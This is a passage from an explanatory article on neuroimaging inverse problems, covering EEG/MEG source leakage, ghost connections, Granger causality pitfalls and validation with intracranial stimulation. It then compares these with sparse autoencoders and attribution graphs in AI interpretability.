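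These measures also discard real coupling. If two areas follow a 10 Hz rhythm with a constant lag, the imaginary value is 1 for a lag of 25 milliseconds, 0.59 for 10 milliseconds and 0.31 for 5 milliseconds. It is 0 when there is no lag, and also for a lag of 50 milliseconds, where one signal is an inverted copy of the other. In the epileptic rats, the cortex led the thalamus by 5.5 milliseconds. If that lead stayed constant in an 8 Hz rhythm, which is close to the rate of their discharges, the imaginary value would be only 0.27. A change in lag can therefore look like a change in connection strength.

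The phase lag index uses only the sign of the lag, not its size. If one signal leads in 90% of the samples and trails in 10%, the index is 0.8. A weighted version gives less influence to samples near zero lag, where a little noise can flip the sign. Neither version can detect coupling with exactly zero lag.

Other measures compare the envelopes of two rhythms, which are the curves that trace each rhythm's strength over time. Leakage makes the envelopes similar, so analysts first orthogonalise the signals by removing from one the part that is proportional to the other at the same moment. They then correlate the envelopes, repeat the procedure with the signals swapped, and average the two results.

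Orthogonalisation can itself lead to false findings. *Ghost interactions in MEG/EEG source space* (Palva, Wang and colleagues, 2018) simulated two sources with a consistent lag of about a quarter of a cycle but independently varying strengths. At that lag, orthogonalisation removes very little, because the signals already have almost no zero-lag correlation. Each measured envelope still contains some of the other source's strength, so the envelopes appear coupled.

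Panachakel argues that connectivity measured before and after a leakage correction should count as two different quantities. The correction changes the signals, so a low value afterwards may mean that two areas are unconnected or that they are connected with little lag.

### How one real connection becomes many

Measures that ignore zero lag protect against leakage from a single source, but not against leakage from two sources that really interact. Suppose area A drives area B with a lag, and each leaks into one silent neighbour, A′ and B′ respectively. The estimates for A′ and B′ are then weaker copies of A and B. Weakening a signal does not change its phase, so the copies have the same lag as the originals, and these measures can report an interaction between A′ and B′ that does not exist.

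An imaginary phase-locking measure will therefore show four equally strong connections: the true one between A and B, and false ones between A and B′, A′ and B, and A′ and B′. Palva and colleagues call the false ones ghost interactions. If A and B each leaked into eight neighbours, one real connection would appear as 81, 80 of them ghosts. Noise weakens the ghosts and can hide some, but a longer recording makes the rest easier to detect.

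Palva and colleagues first demonstrated this on a grid of 169 simulated sources. When no sources interacted, the ordinary phase-locking value produced false connections between neighbours, and the imaginary version produced none. When they coupled two distant sources, both measures produced false connections around the true one.

The researchers then used a realistic model of one man's head. They simulated independent activity in 400 areas of cortex, except for two coupled areas, one at the back of each hemisphere. They calculated the sensor signals, applied a minimum-norm inverse, and examined all 79,800 pairs of areas, only one of which had a real connection. The imaginary phase-locking value, the weighted phase lag index and the orthogonalised envelope correlation all produced many ghost connections around the real one. Coupling a frontal area with a parietal area gave the same pattern.

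Signals from neighbouring brain areas still mix even when the areas are larger. Palva and colleagues found leakage over similar distances whether they divided the cortex into 68 areas or 400.

Keeping only the strongest connection in each neighbourhood can also fail. Suppose two separate pairs of sources interact, A₁ with B₁ and A₂ with B₂. Each source has variance 1, and the estimate at every location has independent noise of variance 1. The coherence within each pair is then 0.5. If a silent location between A₁ and A₂ receives 80% of the amplitude of each, and another between B₁ and B₂ does the same, the coherence between the two silent locations is 0.56. This ghost connection is stronger than either real one because it combines the signals of both pairs.

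A better approach is to correct all the areas together. In 2015, Colclough and colleagues introduced symmetric orthogonalisation, which removes every zero-lag correlation between areas. This can remove the copy of A from A′ before the analyst looks for lagged coupling. According to Palva and colleagues, such methods greatly reduce ghosts in envelope correlations. The method has become common in magnetoencephalography. *Nonparametric Correlation Estimator via Solving Cubic Equations* (2026) calls it a standard remedy, and *MEG-GPT* (2025), which trains a language-model-style network on brain recordings, applies it to 52 areas.

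Symmetric orthogonalisation still removes real zero-lag coupling, and it cannot separate more areas than the sensors can distinguish. In the three-source example, the minimum-norm estimate for source 3 always equals the sum of the other two estimates, so no correction can make all three uncorrelated without reducing at least one to zero.

Ghost interactions are especially misleading in a causal graph because they can have the right direction and lag but connect the wrong areas. An arrow from A′ to B′ implies that stimulating A′ would change B′, although neither area takes part in the real interaction.

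### Why Granger causality fails on mixed signals

Granger causality can produce false arrows even when no sources interact. Suppose source a follows a(t) = 0.9·a(t−1) + e(t), and source b is a fresh random value at each step. The sources are independent, and both e and b have variance 1. The first electrode records a + b, and the second records only b.

Predicting the next value at the first electrode requires knowing a. The electrode's own past gives only the sum of a and b, but the second electrode's past shows how much of that sum was b. Adding the second electrode's past to the prediction lowers the error variance from 2.48 to 2, so F from the second electrode to the first is 0.22. The test therefore gives an arrow from the second electrode to the first, although the brain in this example has no connections.

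*Assessing brain effective connectivity from EEG* (Haufe, Nikulin and colleagues, 2012) tested a case with one real connection, from a source on the left side of the brain to one on the right. Granger causality found the correct direction when applied to the source signals. The researchers then applied it to a simulated recording from 59 electrodes, which included ten background sources and sensor noise. With a common significance test, most electrodes appeared to influence their closest neighbours, and some significant connections appeared to start on the right. Neighbouring electrodes record similar brain signals with different noise, so each helps to predict the other.

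The choice of reference electrode also affects the results, because EEG measures differences in voltage and each channel therefore contains whatever the reference picks up. In the same simulation, the phase-slope index, which infers direction from how the phase difference changes with frequency, showed the correct flow from left to right when the reference was on the nose. When the reference was instead an electrode that strongly detected the left source, areas on the right appeared to drive areas on the left. *A critical assessment of connectivity measures for EEG data*, the version published in 2013, concludes that volume conduction "severely limits" what researchers can infer about the brain from connections between sensors.

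It therefore makes sense to invert the mixture before running the Granger test. With two sources and two electrodes, subtracting the second recording from the first recovers source a exactly, and the false arrow disappears. Real inversions leave some leakage. If the estimate of a still contains 20% of b, F falls from 0.22 to 0.03, but the false arrow would still be clearly significant in a one-minute recording at 200 samples per second.

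How much error remains depends on whether the inverse method suits the sources. In the simulation by Haufe and colleagues, Granger causality found the correct connection on sparse source estimates but no significant connection on minimum-norm or beamformer estimates. The simulated sources were two isolated points, which closely match what a sparse method assumes. *Good practice for conducting and reporting MEG research* recommends analysing connectivity on source estimates, but only when the inversion separates the sources well enough.

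Haufe and colleagues also propose checking the result by running the recording backwards. If one source really drives another after a delay, reversing time should reverse the apparent direction. A mixture of independent sources has the same correlations in both directions of time, so its false arrow does not reverse. In the example of a and b, F from the second electrode to the first is 0.22 in both directions of time, so comparing the two results cancels the false arrow. The check can't remove ghosts, because a copy of a lagged connection reverses along with the original.

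## Has EEG inversion been tested against known sources and connections?

Before operating on some patients with epilepsy, surgeons implant electrodes in the brain to find where the seizures start. A small current between two neighbouring contacts on one of these electrodes creates an electrical source in a precisely known place. If the patient also wears an EEG cap, researchers can invert the scalp recording to estimate the source's location and measure how far that estimate is from the stimulated site. Known connections are much harder to obtain, and most tests of estimated connections use simulated brains.

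### Finding a source in a known place

In *Simultaneous human intracerebral stimulation and HD-EEG, ground-truth for source localization methods*, Mikulan, Russo and colleagues (2020) published recordings from seven patients wearing 256-electrode nets. In 61 sessions, the team sent half-millisecond pulses of 0.1 to 5 milliamps between adjacent contacts in the brain. They averaged the responses within each session and estimated the source with minimum norm and two of its variants. By changing the settings and leaving out some electrodes, they produced 4,800 estimates per session.

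The peak of the best estimate was on average 5.4 millimetres from the stimulated site, but with other settings the error reached about 50 millimetres. The researchers could pick out the best estimate only because they already knew where the stimulated site was. Even in the sessions where a method achieved the best result, only 2% to 6% of its estimates did.

The 5.4 millimetres also describes only the peak. The team calculated how far the estimated current spread from the true site, weighting stronger currents more heavily, and got about 4 centimetres for all three methods. This spread, called source leakage, matters more than the peak for a causal graph.

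Pascarella, Mikulan and colleagues (2023), in *An in–vivo validation of ESI methods with focal sources*, tested ten inverse methods on the same recordings. With the best settings for each session, the average error ranged from 12 millimetres for the most accurate methods to 25 for the least. These errors are larger than 5.4 millimetres because each average covers a single method. When they took the best result from any method and any number of electrodes, the average error was 5 millimetres.

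The most accurate methods assumed a few point-like sources, which is almost exactly what a pulse between two contacts produces. The researchers also gave the dipole-fitting method the correct number of sources, which was one. Minimum norm had large errors, and its results depended heavily on its settings.

The methods that spread activity over the whole cortex worked best with the setting meant for very noisy data, although these recordings were unusually clean. Pascarella and colleagues suspect that errors in the head model acted like extra noise. They also found that agreement between methods gives analysts who don't know the true source only a rough guide to accuracy. Errors tended to be smaller when the ten methods agreed, but in some sessions the methods agreed closely on the wrong place.

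An error of 1 or 2 centimetres can put a source in the wrong area. The human cortex covers roughly 2,000 square centimetres, so each of the 400 areas in the simulations by Palva and colleagues is a little over 2 centimetres across.

### Skull conductivity and depth

In *Validating EEG source imaging using intracranial electrical stimulation* (2023), Unnwongse, Rampp and colleagues used 37 scalp electrodes and fitted a single dipole to each averaged response. They repeated every fit with 11 skull conductivities, from 1/8 to 1/330 of the scalp's. The table gives the average error in millimetres for three of these, including 1/80, the standard value for adults.

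| Depth of source below the skull | Skull at 1/8 of scalp | Skull at 1/16 | Skull at 1/80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 mm | 16.6 | 13.8 | 14.4 |
| 20 to 30 mm | 13.3 | 12.5 | 16.8 |
| Over 40 mm | 10.7 | 12.8 | 23.4 |
| All depths | 13.2 | 12.8 | 18.2 |

A deep source produces the same kind of smearing on the scalp as a poorly conducting skull. If the model's skull conducts worse than the real one, the inversion attributes too much of the smearing to the skull and puts the source too close to the surface. If it conducts better, the estimate is too deep. The choice of conductivity made little difference for sources within 20 millimetres of the skull, but for the deepest ones the standard value gave more than twice the error of 1/8. Averaging more pulses cannot correct this, because the wrong conductivity shifts every estimate in the same direction.

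Doctors cannot yet routinely measure a patient's skull conductivity. Unnwongse and colleagues cite a review of 20 studies in which conductivity averaged 0.016 siemens per metre, with a larger standard deviation of 0.019.

The 3,619 stimulation locations mentioned in the study's abstract are repeated fits of 341 averaged responses from nine of the 11 patients. The significance tests treat the fits as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The researchers also found that the error grew by about 0.9 millimetres for each hole surgeons had drilled in the skull. With only nine patients, other differences between the patients could explain this.

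### Why a pulse is easier to find than brain activity

A stimulation pulse has many advantages as a target, including that researchers know when it occurs and can repeat it exactly. Averaging 60 pulses reduces unrelated background activity nearly eightfold. The source is a few millimetres long, and no other source is active at the same moment in every repetition. To locate it, an inverse method has to estimate only six numbers, three for position and three for the strength and direction of the current. Pascarella and colleagues give this as one reason 32 electrodes located the pulse about as accurately as 256.

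Spontaneous activity happens once, at a time the experimenter doesn't control. It often involves several areas at once and can cover a large patch of cortex rather than a single point. Pascarella and colleagues say their results do not extend to multiple sources or to sources of appreciable size. Mikulan and colleagues chose pulses over natural brain rhythms because a rhythm recorded at an implanted contact may come from somewhere nearby. The pulse is therefore a more exact standard, but they warn that it is not a physiological signal.

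The pulses are harder to localize than brain activity in some respects. They contain very high frequencies, at which it may be less accurate to assume that scalp voltages depend only on the currents at the same moment. The head models also left out the holes drilled in the skull.

Errors are larger for real seizures. Unnwongse and colleagues cite one study in which the estimated source lay on average 47 millimetres from where implanted electrodes recorded the seizure's start, and another in which the median distance was 30 to 33 millimetres. Part of the difference may arise because implanted electrodes sample only part of the brain and can miss the true starting point.

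The results look better under a coarser standard. *EEG source imaging concordance with intracranial EEG and epileptologist review* (Cox, Danoun and colleagues, 2021) compared source estimates from 87 patients with the regions where implanted electrodes recorded the start of seizures. The study counted an estimate as correct if it fell in the same part of a lobe as the recorded onset. All the estimates were correct in 74% of patients, and at least one was correct in 95%. Estimates this precise could help a surgeon decide where to look, but a causal graph usually needs smaller regions.

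### Do head models predict the right voltages?

Localisation errors come from both the inverse method and the head model. Piastra and colleagues (2024), in *How to assess the accuracy of volume conduction models?*, tested the head model separately. In three patients, they stimulated pairs of implanted contacts, recorded the voltages at the others and compared them with the model's predictions. The simplest model contained scalp, skull and brain. A second added the fluid around the brain, and a third also separated grey matter from white.

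Adding detail to the models barely improved their predictions, and the errors differed much more between patients than between models. In 80% of the combinations of stimulated and recording contacts, the prediction was within 40 microvolts of the measurement, which Piastra and colleagues describe as a relative error of 10%.

That percentage measures the error relative to the overall size of the signals in that patient, not the voltage at the contact in question. In one patient, whose overall signal size was 332 microvolts, if a distant contact recorded 5 microvolts and the model predicted zero, the error would be only 1.5%. The lowest relative errors, about 2%, came from contacts 35 to 45 millimetres from the stimulation, where weak signals may make the predictions look better than they are.

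The test also provides little information about the strength of the field, because the equipment sampled only once per millisecond, too slowly to capture the height of a 0.3-millisecond pulse. The team therefore multiplied all the predictions by 200, the number that gave the best fit. This scaling doesn't change the shape of the predicted field, and that shape determines where an inverse method places a single source.

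A more serious limitation for scalp EEG is that all the contacts in the comparison were inside the skull. The experiment therefore did not test how well the models predict voltages outside the skull, although the skull was a major source of error for Unnwongse and colleagues. Piastra and colleagues also cite an experiment by Huang and colleagues in which the current did cross the skull, from scalp electrodes to contacts in the brain. More detailed models did not consistently predict better in that experiment either, across ten participants.

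### Why a correct location leaves the arrow open

Suppose an inversion puts two sources, A and B, in exactly the right places, and the activity in A comes first. Swapping their time courses would leave the localisation error at zero but reverse any arrow based on timing.

Minimum norm estimates each moment independently, and a beamformer uses only the correlations between electrodes at the same moment. If we shuffled the order of the samples in a recording, both methods would therefore find the same amount of activity in the same places. A test of location would give the same score, even though the shuffling would destroy all the evidence about which source leads.

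Locating A and B perfectly also cannot rule out a hidden common cause, because they are in the same places whether or not one exists.

The stimulation experiments could in principle test a causal connection between brain areas, because each pulse is an intervention whose effects could be measured elsewhere in the brain. But the data Mikulan and colleagues published end 10 milliseconds after each pulse, too early to show much of the response in connected areas. Their analysis used only the 2 milliseconds on either side of the pulse, when the scalp electrodes mainly record the injected current.

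Estimates of connections also seem to depend more on the choice of method than estimates of source locations do. Pascarella and colleagues cite a study by Mahjoory and colleagues that applied three inverse methods to recordings of people at rest. The estimated locations were more consistent across methods than the estimated connections.

### Simulated connections

Haufe and Ewald designed a benchmark with two sources of interest among 500 independent background sources. The two sources lie in different eighths of the brain and produce alpha rhythms (8 to 13 cycles per second). In half of the simulated recordings, on average, one drives the other after a delay, and in the rest they are independent. The analyst has to identify which eighths contain the two sources, whether one drives the other, and if so, which.

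An analyst gains 1 point for a correct answer about whether a connection exists or which direction it runs, loses 2 points for a wrong answer, and gets 0 for no answer. The direction counts as correct only if the analyst has also found both sources and the connection.

The researchers tried an ordinary pipeline on 100 recordings. It located the sources with a beamformer, detected connections from lagged coupling between electrodes, and inferred direction with the phase-slope index. Its average scores were 0.54 out of 1 for location, 0.52 for the existence of a connection and 0.00 for direction.

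We can roughly convert the last two scores into numbers of recordings. The pipeline always gave an answer on whether a connection existed, so a score of 0.52 means it was right in 84 of the 100 recordings. For direction, an average of zero means two correct answers for every wrong one. The standard error of 0.05 then implies about 8 correct answers, 4 wrong ones and 88 recordings with no answer. About 50 of the recordings contained a connection, so the pipeline found the right direction in roughly one in six of them.

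Haufe and Ewald presented the pipeline as an example and chose its thresholds arbitrarily, so a better pipeline might give an answer more often. But the task was also easy, because it had only two interacting sources and one-way influence, a location estimate several centimetres off could still count as correct, and the pipeline used the same head model that generated the data.

They also propose a check for real recordings, where nobody knows the true connections. The analyst estimates the sources from the recording, scrambles the timing of each one separately to remove any interaction, and uses the lead field to convert them into an artificial EEG. The analyst repeats this many times and analyses each artificial recording in the usual way to see how often the pipeline finds connections between independent sources. Ordinary shuffling of the electrode signals would not show this, because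 it also removes the correlations that volume conduction creates. The check cannot detect the ghost interactions from the previous section, since those appear only when some sources really interact.

### When the best pipeline depends on the noise

Allouch, Yochum and colleagues (2020), in *Mean-field modeling of brain-scale dynamics for the evaluation of EEG source-space networks*, used a more biologically detailed simulator, COALIA, which models different types of neuron within each area of cortex. They simulated epileptic spikes in four areas, which spread to three others after 30 milliseconds. They then used two inverse methods and two measures of connection to try to recover the network from the simulated EEG.

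With 256 electrodes and a moderate amount of noise, the accuracy scores were:

| Inverse method | Phase-locking value | Weighted phase lag index |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted minimum norm | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| eLORETA | 0.39 | 0.13 |

The weighted phase lag index, which ignores coupling at zero lag, was part of both the best and the worst combination. An analyst therefore cannot choose the inverse method and the connection measure separately. The ranking also changed with the noise level, and minimum norm with the phase-locking value did best when there was less noise. Allouch and colleagues cite a study by Tait and colleagues in which eLORETA outperformed weighted minimum norm.

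The scores are more useful for comparing methods than for measuring the percentage of connections each method gets right. The paper defines accuracy as the proportion of all connections, present and absent, that the method classifies correctly. With 66 areas and only seven in the true network, nearly all possible connections are absent, so even a method that found none of the real connections would score above 0.7 by that definition. The published scores must therefore leave out most of the absent connections.

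The number of electrodes mattered more here than in the stimulation tests, since separating seven sources takes much more information than locating one strong source. Going from 64 to 256 electrodes significantly improved the network, but going from 128 to 256 did not.

Neither measure of connection indicates direction. The simulation contained a known 30-millisecond delay from one group of areas to the other, but the test did not measure whether a method could recover that direction. Allouch and colleagues suggest trying Granger causality on the simulated data.

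### Comparing MEG with electrodes inside the brain

*Validating MEG estimated resting-state connectome with intracranial EEG* (Afnan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) compared connections estimated from MEG with connections measured by electrodes implanted in the brain. MEG has the same inversion problem as EEG, though the skull distorts magnetic fields less than electric ones. The implanted-electrode recordings came from an atlas of 110 patients with epilepsy, which includes only electrodes in healthy tissue. The researchers inverted MEG recordings from 45 healthy people, calculated what electrodes at the atlas positions would have recorded, and measured the connections between regions in both datasets.

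The atlas covered 1,278 pairs of regions, or 44% of the total. For connections based on how the strengths of two rhythms rise and fall together, the MEG and atlas maps had correlations of about 0.25 to 0.37, depending on the frequency. The highest correlation, 0.37, was in the beta band (13 to 30 cycles per second), where one map accounts for only about 14% of the variation in the other.

Correcting for leakage lowered the agreement, with the beta-band correlation falling from 0.37 to 0.26. Afnan and colleagues argue that the correction removes real zero-lag coupling along with the false coupling caused by leakage. Connections measured with implanted electrodes, which pick up little leakage, also weakened somewhat after the correction, which supports their argument.

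But leakage could also have raised the original agreement. Leakage is strongest between neighbouring regions, and real connections in the atlas also weaken with distance, so a map that showed only leakage would resemble the atlas to some extent. The researchers tested significance by randomly reassigning the pairs of regions, which removes this shared effect of distance from the shuffled data. A significant correlation could therefore mean only that both maps show stronger connections between nearby regions.

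The atlas is an imperfect standard too. It comes from different people, and some pairs of regions have data from only one patient. When the researchers kept only pairs with data from at least three patients, the beta-band correlation rose to 0.6 without the leakage correction and 0.45 with it. Noise in the atlas may explain part of the disagreement, although these pairs covered only 10% of the possible connections. All the measures in the comparison were undirected, so even perfect agreement would not have tested the direction of any connection.

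## What filters the activations of an AI system?

In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Chris Olah lists the advantages of studying an artificial neural network instead of a brain. Researchers can record every neuron without noise, on as many inputs as they like, and they know the strength of every connection. Even a complete map of the brain's wiring would not include the connection strengths. Interpretability researchers still speak of hidden variables because they doubt that single neurons are the right variables for a causal graph.

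### More features than dimensions

For each input, a layer of a network produces a list of m numbers, the activation vector a. It would be convenient if each number tracked one property, such as whether a text is in French, but many neurons respond to several unrelated properties. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than the layer has dimensions. In a survey of the subject, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use a model that amounts to

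a = Df + error

Each column of D is the direction of one feature, and f lists how strongly each feature is present. D has more columns than rows, so some directions must overlap. The equation has the same form as the one for EEG, v = Lj + noise.

Overlap does little harm if most features are absent from most inputs. In Shi and colleagues' smallest example, two features share a single number, a = f₁ − f₂, where each feature is either 0 or 1. If a is positive, feature 1 is on, and if a is negative, feature 2 is on. This rule fails only when both are on, because they cancel and a is 0. If each feature is on for 1% of inputs, independently of the other, the rule accounts for 99% of each feature's variance. The best linear rule accounts for only half, however rare the features are.

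Some combinations of active features cannot be recovered by any rule. For example, three features can share two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart. If all three are equally strong, they add up to zero, and the layer's activations are the same as if none were active. Similarly, EEG cannot detect patterns of brain current that produce no voltage at any electrode.

Superposition is easy to demonstrate in toy models, where researchers choose the features. The evidence from trained language models is weaker. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which neurons that responded to a compound word also responded to unrelated phrases, but the summed activations of three neurons identified one compound word almost perfectly. This is consistent with superposition, although the experimenters did not try to show that the layer held more features than neurons.

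Neurons can also respond to several properties for other reasons. Two features with perpendicular directions don't overlap, but if both directions lie at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes, every neuron responds to both. Random starting weights can also leave several features on one neuron, even when the layer has enough neurons for each feature to have its own. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each explanation contributes in a trained model. The EEG equation follows from the physics of electric fields, whereas a = Df + error is a working hypothesis about how networks store information.

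### Estimating D and f together

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) estimates both D and f from a large collection of activations. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, use a plain version:

z = ReLU(Wa + b)  
â = Dz  
loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first line is the encoder, which takes weighted sums of the activations and uses ReLU to replace negative results with zero. The entries of z, called latents, are the SAE's estimates of the features. The second line rebuilds the activations from the latents. Training adjusts W, b and D to reduce the loss, which combines the reconstruction error with the sum of the absolute latent values. The researcher chooses λ and the number of latents.

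The penalty on absolute values is the same one that sparse methods use in EEG and fMRI, and it similarly makes active features look weaker than they are. Suppose that one feature is active with strength 1 and its column in D has length 1. The loss is then (1 − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the estimate is 0.9 instead of 1.

Later designs enforce sparsity in other ways. A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of the largest latents for each input, and a JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each latent. All of these designs still rely on the assumption that only a few features are active at once.

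### A sparse answer to the three-source example

The lead field from the three-source EEG example can also describe three features stored in two dimensions:

a₁ = f₁ + f₃  
a₂ = f₂ + f₃

The rows of D are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). The table shows the estimates with the smallest sum of absolute values that fit the activations exactly.

| True features 1, 2 and 3 | Activations | Sparse estimate |
|---|---|---|
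| 0, 0, 1 | (1, 1) | 0, 0, 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | (1, 1) | 0, 0, 1 |
| 1, 0.6, 0 | (1, 0.6) | 0.4, 0, 0.6 |

As in EEG, the rule is right when feature 3 acts alone and wrong when features 1 and 2 are active together. Shortening the third column to length 1, as SAEs usually require, doesn't change this, because the penalty for feature 3 becomes 1.41, which is still less than the combined penalty of 2 for features 1 and 2.

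The rule's accuracy therefore depends on how often features occur together. If each feature is on for 1% of inputs, independently of the others, feature 3 is the true cause in 99 out of 100 cases where the activations are (1, 1). If features 1 and 2 are still each on for 1% of inputs, but each is on half the time the other is, the rule is right in only about two out of three of these cases. This may be common, because properties of text often occur together in this way.

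So far D has been known. If the SAE has to learn it, feature 3 may not exist at all. Suppose that the network uses only features 1 and 2, each either on or off, and the SAE has room for three latents. It can learn the encoder

z₁ = ReLU(a₁ − a₂)  
z₂ = ReLU(a₂ − a₁)  
z₃ = ReLU(a₁ + a₂ − 1)

When both features are on, only the third latent is active. With the D above, this SAE reconstructs every possible activation perfectly and has a smaller penalty than an SAE with one latent for each real feature. Training therefore favours adding a third latent that corresponds to no real feature. Shi and colleagues describe the same incentive in real SAEs, where one latent for a combination of properties incurs a smaller penalty than two separate latents.

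The first latent has also changed its meaning, because it is now active only when feature 1 is present without feature 2. Researchers use the term feature absorption for cases like this, where a specific latent takes over cases from a general one. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature for US cities except New York and Los Angeles.

### From features to an attribution graph

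An SAE describes the activations at one place in a network, but a causal graph also needs arrows between places. Many of these arrows pass through a multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of each layer that uses a large set of neurons to transform the activations at one word. The neurons respond nonlinearly, so the effect of one feature on another depends on what else is active.

A transcoder makes these effects easier to calculate by imitating the MLP. It takes the MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output as a sum of a few features. The direct contribution of latent i to the input of a later latent k is then

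zᵢ · (dᵢ · uₖ)

Here dᵢ is the direction that latent i writes and uₖ is the direction that latent k reads. If latent i has a value of 2 and the dot product of the two directions is 0.3, latent i adds 0.6 to latent k's input. The 0.3 comes from the transcoders' weights and is the same for every text.

Ameisen and colleagues, who work at the AI company Anthropic, use a version whose latents read at one layer and help predict the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. They applied it to an 18-layer language model and to the larger Claude 3.5 Haiku. The method has four steps:

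1. Train the transcoder on the model's activations. The largest one for Haiku has 30 million latents, of which about 235 are active at each token (a word or piece of a word).
2. Put the transcoder's predictions in place of the MLPs. The result is called the replacement model.
3. For a single prompt, add error terms equal to the difference between the real and predicted MLP outputs. Also fix the attention patterns, which determine which earlier tokens the model draws on, and the scaling factors at their values from the original run.
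4. Calculate the contribution of each active latent to the later ones and to the output, then remove the less important nodes and arrows. What remains is the attribution graph.

After step 2, the replacement for the 18-layer model gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original had answered correctly with less than 80% confidence. After step 3, the agreement is exact by construction, because the error terms contain everything the transcoder got wrong, so it isn't evidence that the graph is correct.

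The error terms also limit how far back an analyst can trace a cause, since they have outgoing arrows but no incoming ones. In one case, Haiku refused a malware request written with scrambled capital letters. Almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error terms, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace what had triggered the refusal.

Fixing the attention patterns also leaves out the causes that act through them. When Haiku was asked which year the Second World War ended, it chose answer B, 1945. The graph traced this choice to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", which was active on the correct answer. It did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step influenced the choice through the attention patterns.

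A graph can mislead even when the error terms are zero. In the three-latent SAE above, suppose a later feature depends only on a₁, and so only on feature 1. Whenever features 1 and 2 are on together, the arrow in the graph will come from the third latent. An analyst would conclude that the combination matters, although feature 2 has no effect.

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the arrows describe the replacement model, which may work differently from the original. They use each graph to generate hypotheses, which they test by intervening on the original model.

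### How the decomposition compares with a skull or a blood vessel

Several authors compare interpretability with neuroscience, but they focus on other problems. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after an experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. Standard analyses found brain regions that seemed to predict social emotions. *The Dead Salmons* warns that SAEs and other methods can likewise find plausible explanations in networks with random weights. These are statistical false positives, which an analyst could get even with a perfect instrument.

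*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, since it starts from the principle that any claim about a mechanism depends on how researchers measured it. *Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) even writes interpretability as an inverse problem, y = Ax + w. But in that equation x lists the effects of components on the output, and each row of A records which components the researcher chose to alter together, so the researcher already knows A.

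None of these works compares a learned D with a lead field or a blood response. The table's comparison is based on the equations and on how researchers obtain each part of them.

| | fMRI | EEG | AI model with open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What researchers record | Changes in blood oxygen | Voltages on the scalp | The activations themselves |
| What they want to recover | Neural activity in each region | Current at each location | Strength of each feature |
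| What mixes the signal | A slow response, different in each region | Electric fields spreading through the head | Overlapping feature directions, if superposition is real |
| Where the forward model comes from | Physiology, sometimes fitted to the same scan | Physics and a scan of the head | Training on the activations it has to explain |
| What the error contains | Scanner noise and other disturbances | Sensor noise and errors in the head model | Everything the learned features leave out |
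| Order of events | Can appear reversed | Preserved | Known from the order of layers and tokens |
| Direct check on the hidden variable | Implanted electrodes | Implanted electrodes | Only in models with planted features |

The biggest difference is where the forward model comes from. EEG researchers calculate the lead field before they look at the recording. *Enhancing Brain Source Reconstruction by Initializing 3D Neural Networks* (2024) and *Fast ℓ₁-Regularized EEG Source Localization Using Variable Projection* (2025) both treat the lead field as given and estimate only the sources. A basic SAE uses the same sparsity penalty as the second paper because SAEs build on decades of research on sparse coding, as Barez, Wu and colleagues recount in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

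*Latent-Space Causal Discovery from Indirect Neuroimaging Observations* uses a method that looks even more like an SAE. The method trains a neural network to estimate the brain sources, then checks that the lead field maps the estimates back to the recorded EEG. The lead field stays fixed to keep the estimates physically meaningful. If the lead field could change during training and the loss included a sparsity penalty, the method would be very close to an SAE, but nothing would ensure that the estimates corresponded to places in the brain.

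When D can change as well, many more solutions are possible, because multiplying D by any invertible matrix and f by its inverse leaves Df the same. Sparsity rules out many of these alternatives, since most of them make f less sparse, but it can also favour the wrong one, as it did with the spurious feature 3.

The choice of loss affects which features an SAE finds. Shi and colleagues describe an ordinary SAE that used 593 latents for a cluster around a single direction, while an SAE trained to preserve the model's output and later activations used two. Activations varied a lot along that direction, but disrupting it after the first token barely changed the model's output. Hu and colleagues also cite evidence that SAEs trained separately on the same model can find different individual features, although the features span similar subspaces. By contrast, two EEG groups that use the same head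 model and conductivities will calculate the same lead field.

The closest counterpart in brain imaging is therefore blind deconvolution, which also estimates the filter and the hidden signal from the same recording and assumes that the hidden events are rare. But analysts who use blind deconvolution know roughly what a blood response looks like, and nobody knows as much about what the columns of D should be.

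The errors also differ in whether repetition reduces them. Averaging over many pulses reduces the noise in an EEG recording, but running a network again on the same text gives the same activations, apart from small rounding differences, so repetition doesn't reduce the SAE's reconstruction error. That error may contain whole features that the SAE has no latents for. More varied text and a larger dictionary can help.

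AI researchers have an advantage over fMRI researchers because they know the order in which causes can act. In a single run of a language model, influence passes from earlier layers to later ones and never from a later token to an earlier one. There is no delay like that of a slow blood vessel to make a late feature look early. This order rules out many arrows in a causal graph, but a common cause missing from the graph can still produce false arrows among those that remain.

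The lack of a direct check is a more serious problem. Neuroscientists can implant an electrode to learn whether source 3 is active, because source 3 is a place in the brain whether or not anyone has modelled it. Researchers studying a network have already recorded everything, so no finer measurement of the activations can settle a disagreement about whether feature 3 exists.

### Filters that researchers add themselves

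Researchers often average activations over the tokens of a text, which leaves one vector per text. Like the blood response, averaging blends events from different moments, and it makes features look simultaneous when they are not. Suppose a text has two tokens, with feature 1 active at the first and feature 2 at the second. The activations are (1, 0) and then (0, 1), and a sparse method would identify both features correctly. The average of the two vectors is (0.5, 0.5), which the same method would attribute entirely to feature 3.

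Recording only some of the layers can also hide common causes. In most language models, each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, and whatever an early layer writes stays there until a later layer cancels it. A recording from layer 10 may therefore still show a feature written in layer 2. But if the feature affects layers 5 and 12 and disappears before either recording, an analyst who records only those two layers will see two related features without their common cause. A single layer can also show only part of a feature that several layers build up together. Researchers with the weights can go back and record the missing layers, which is rarely possible with a finished brain scan.

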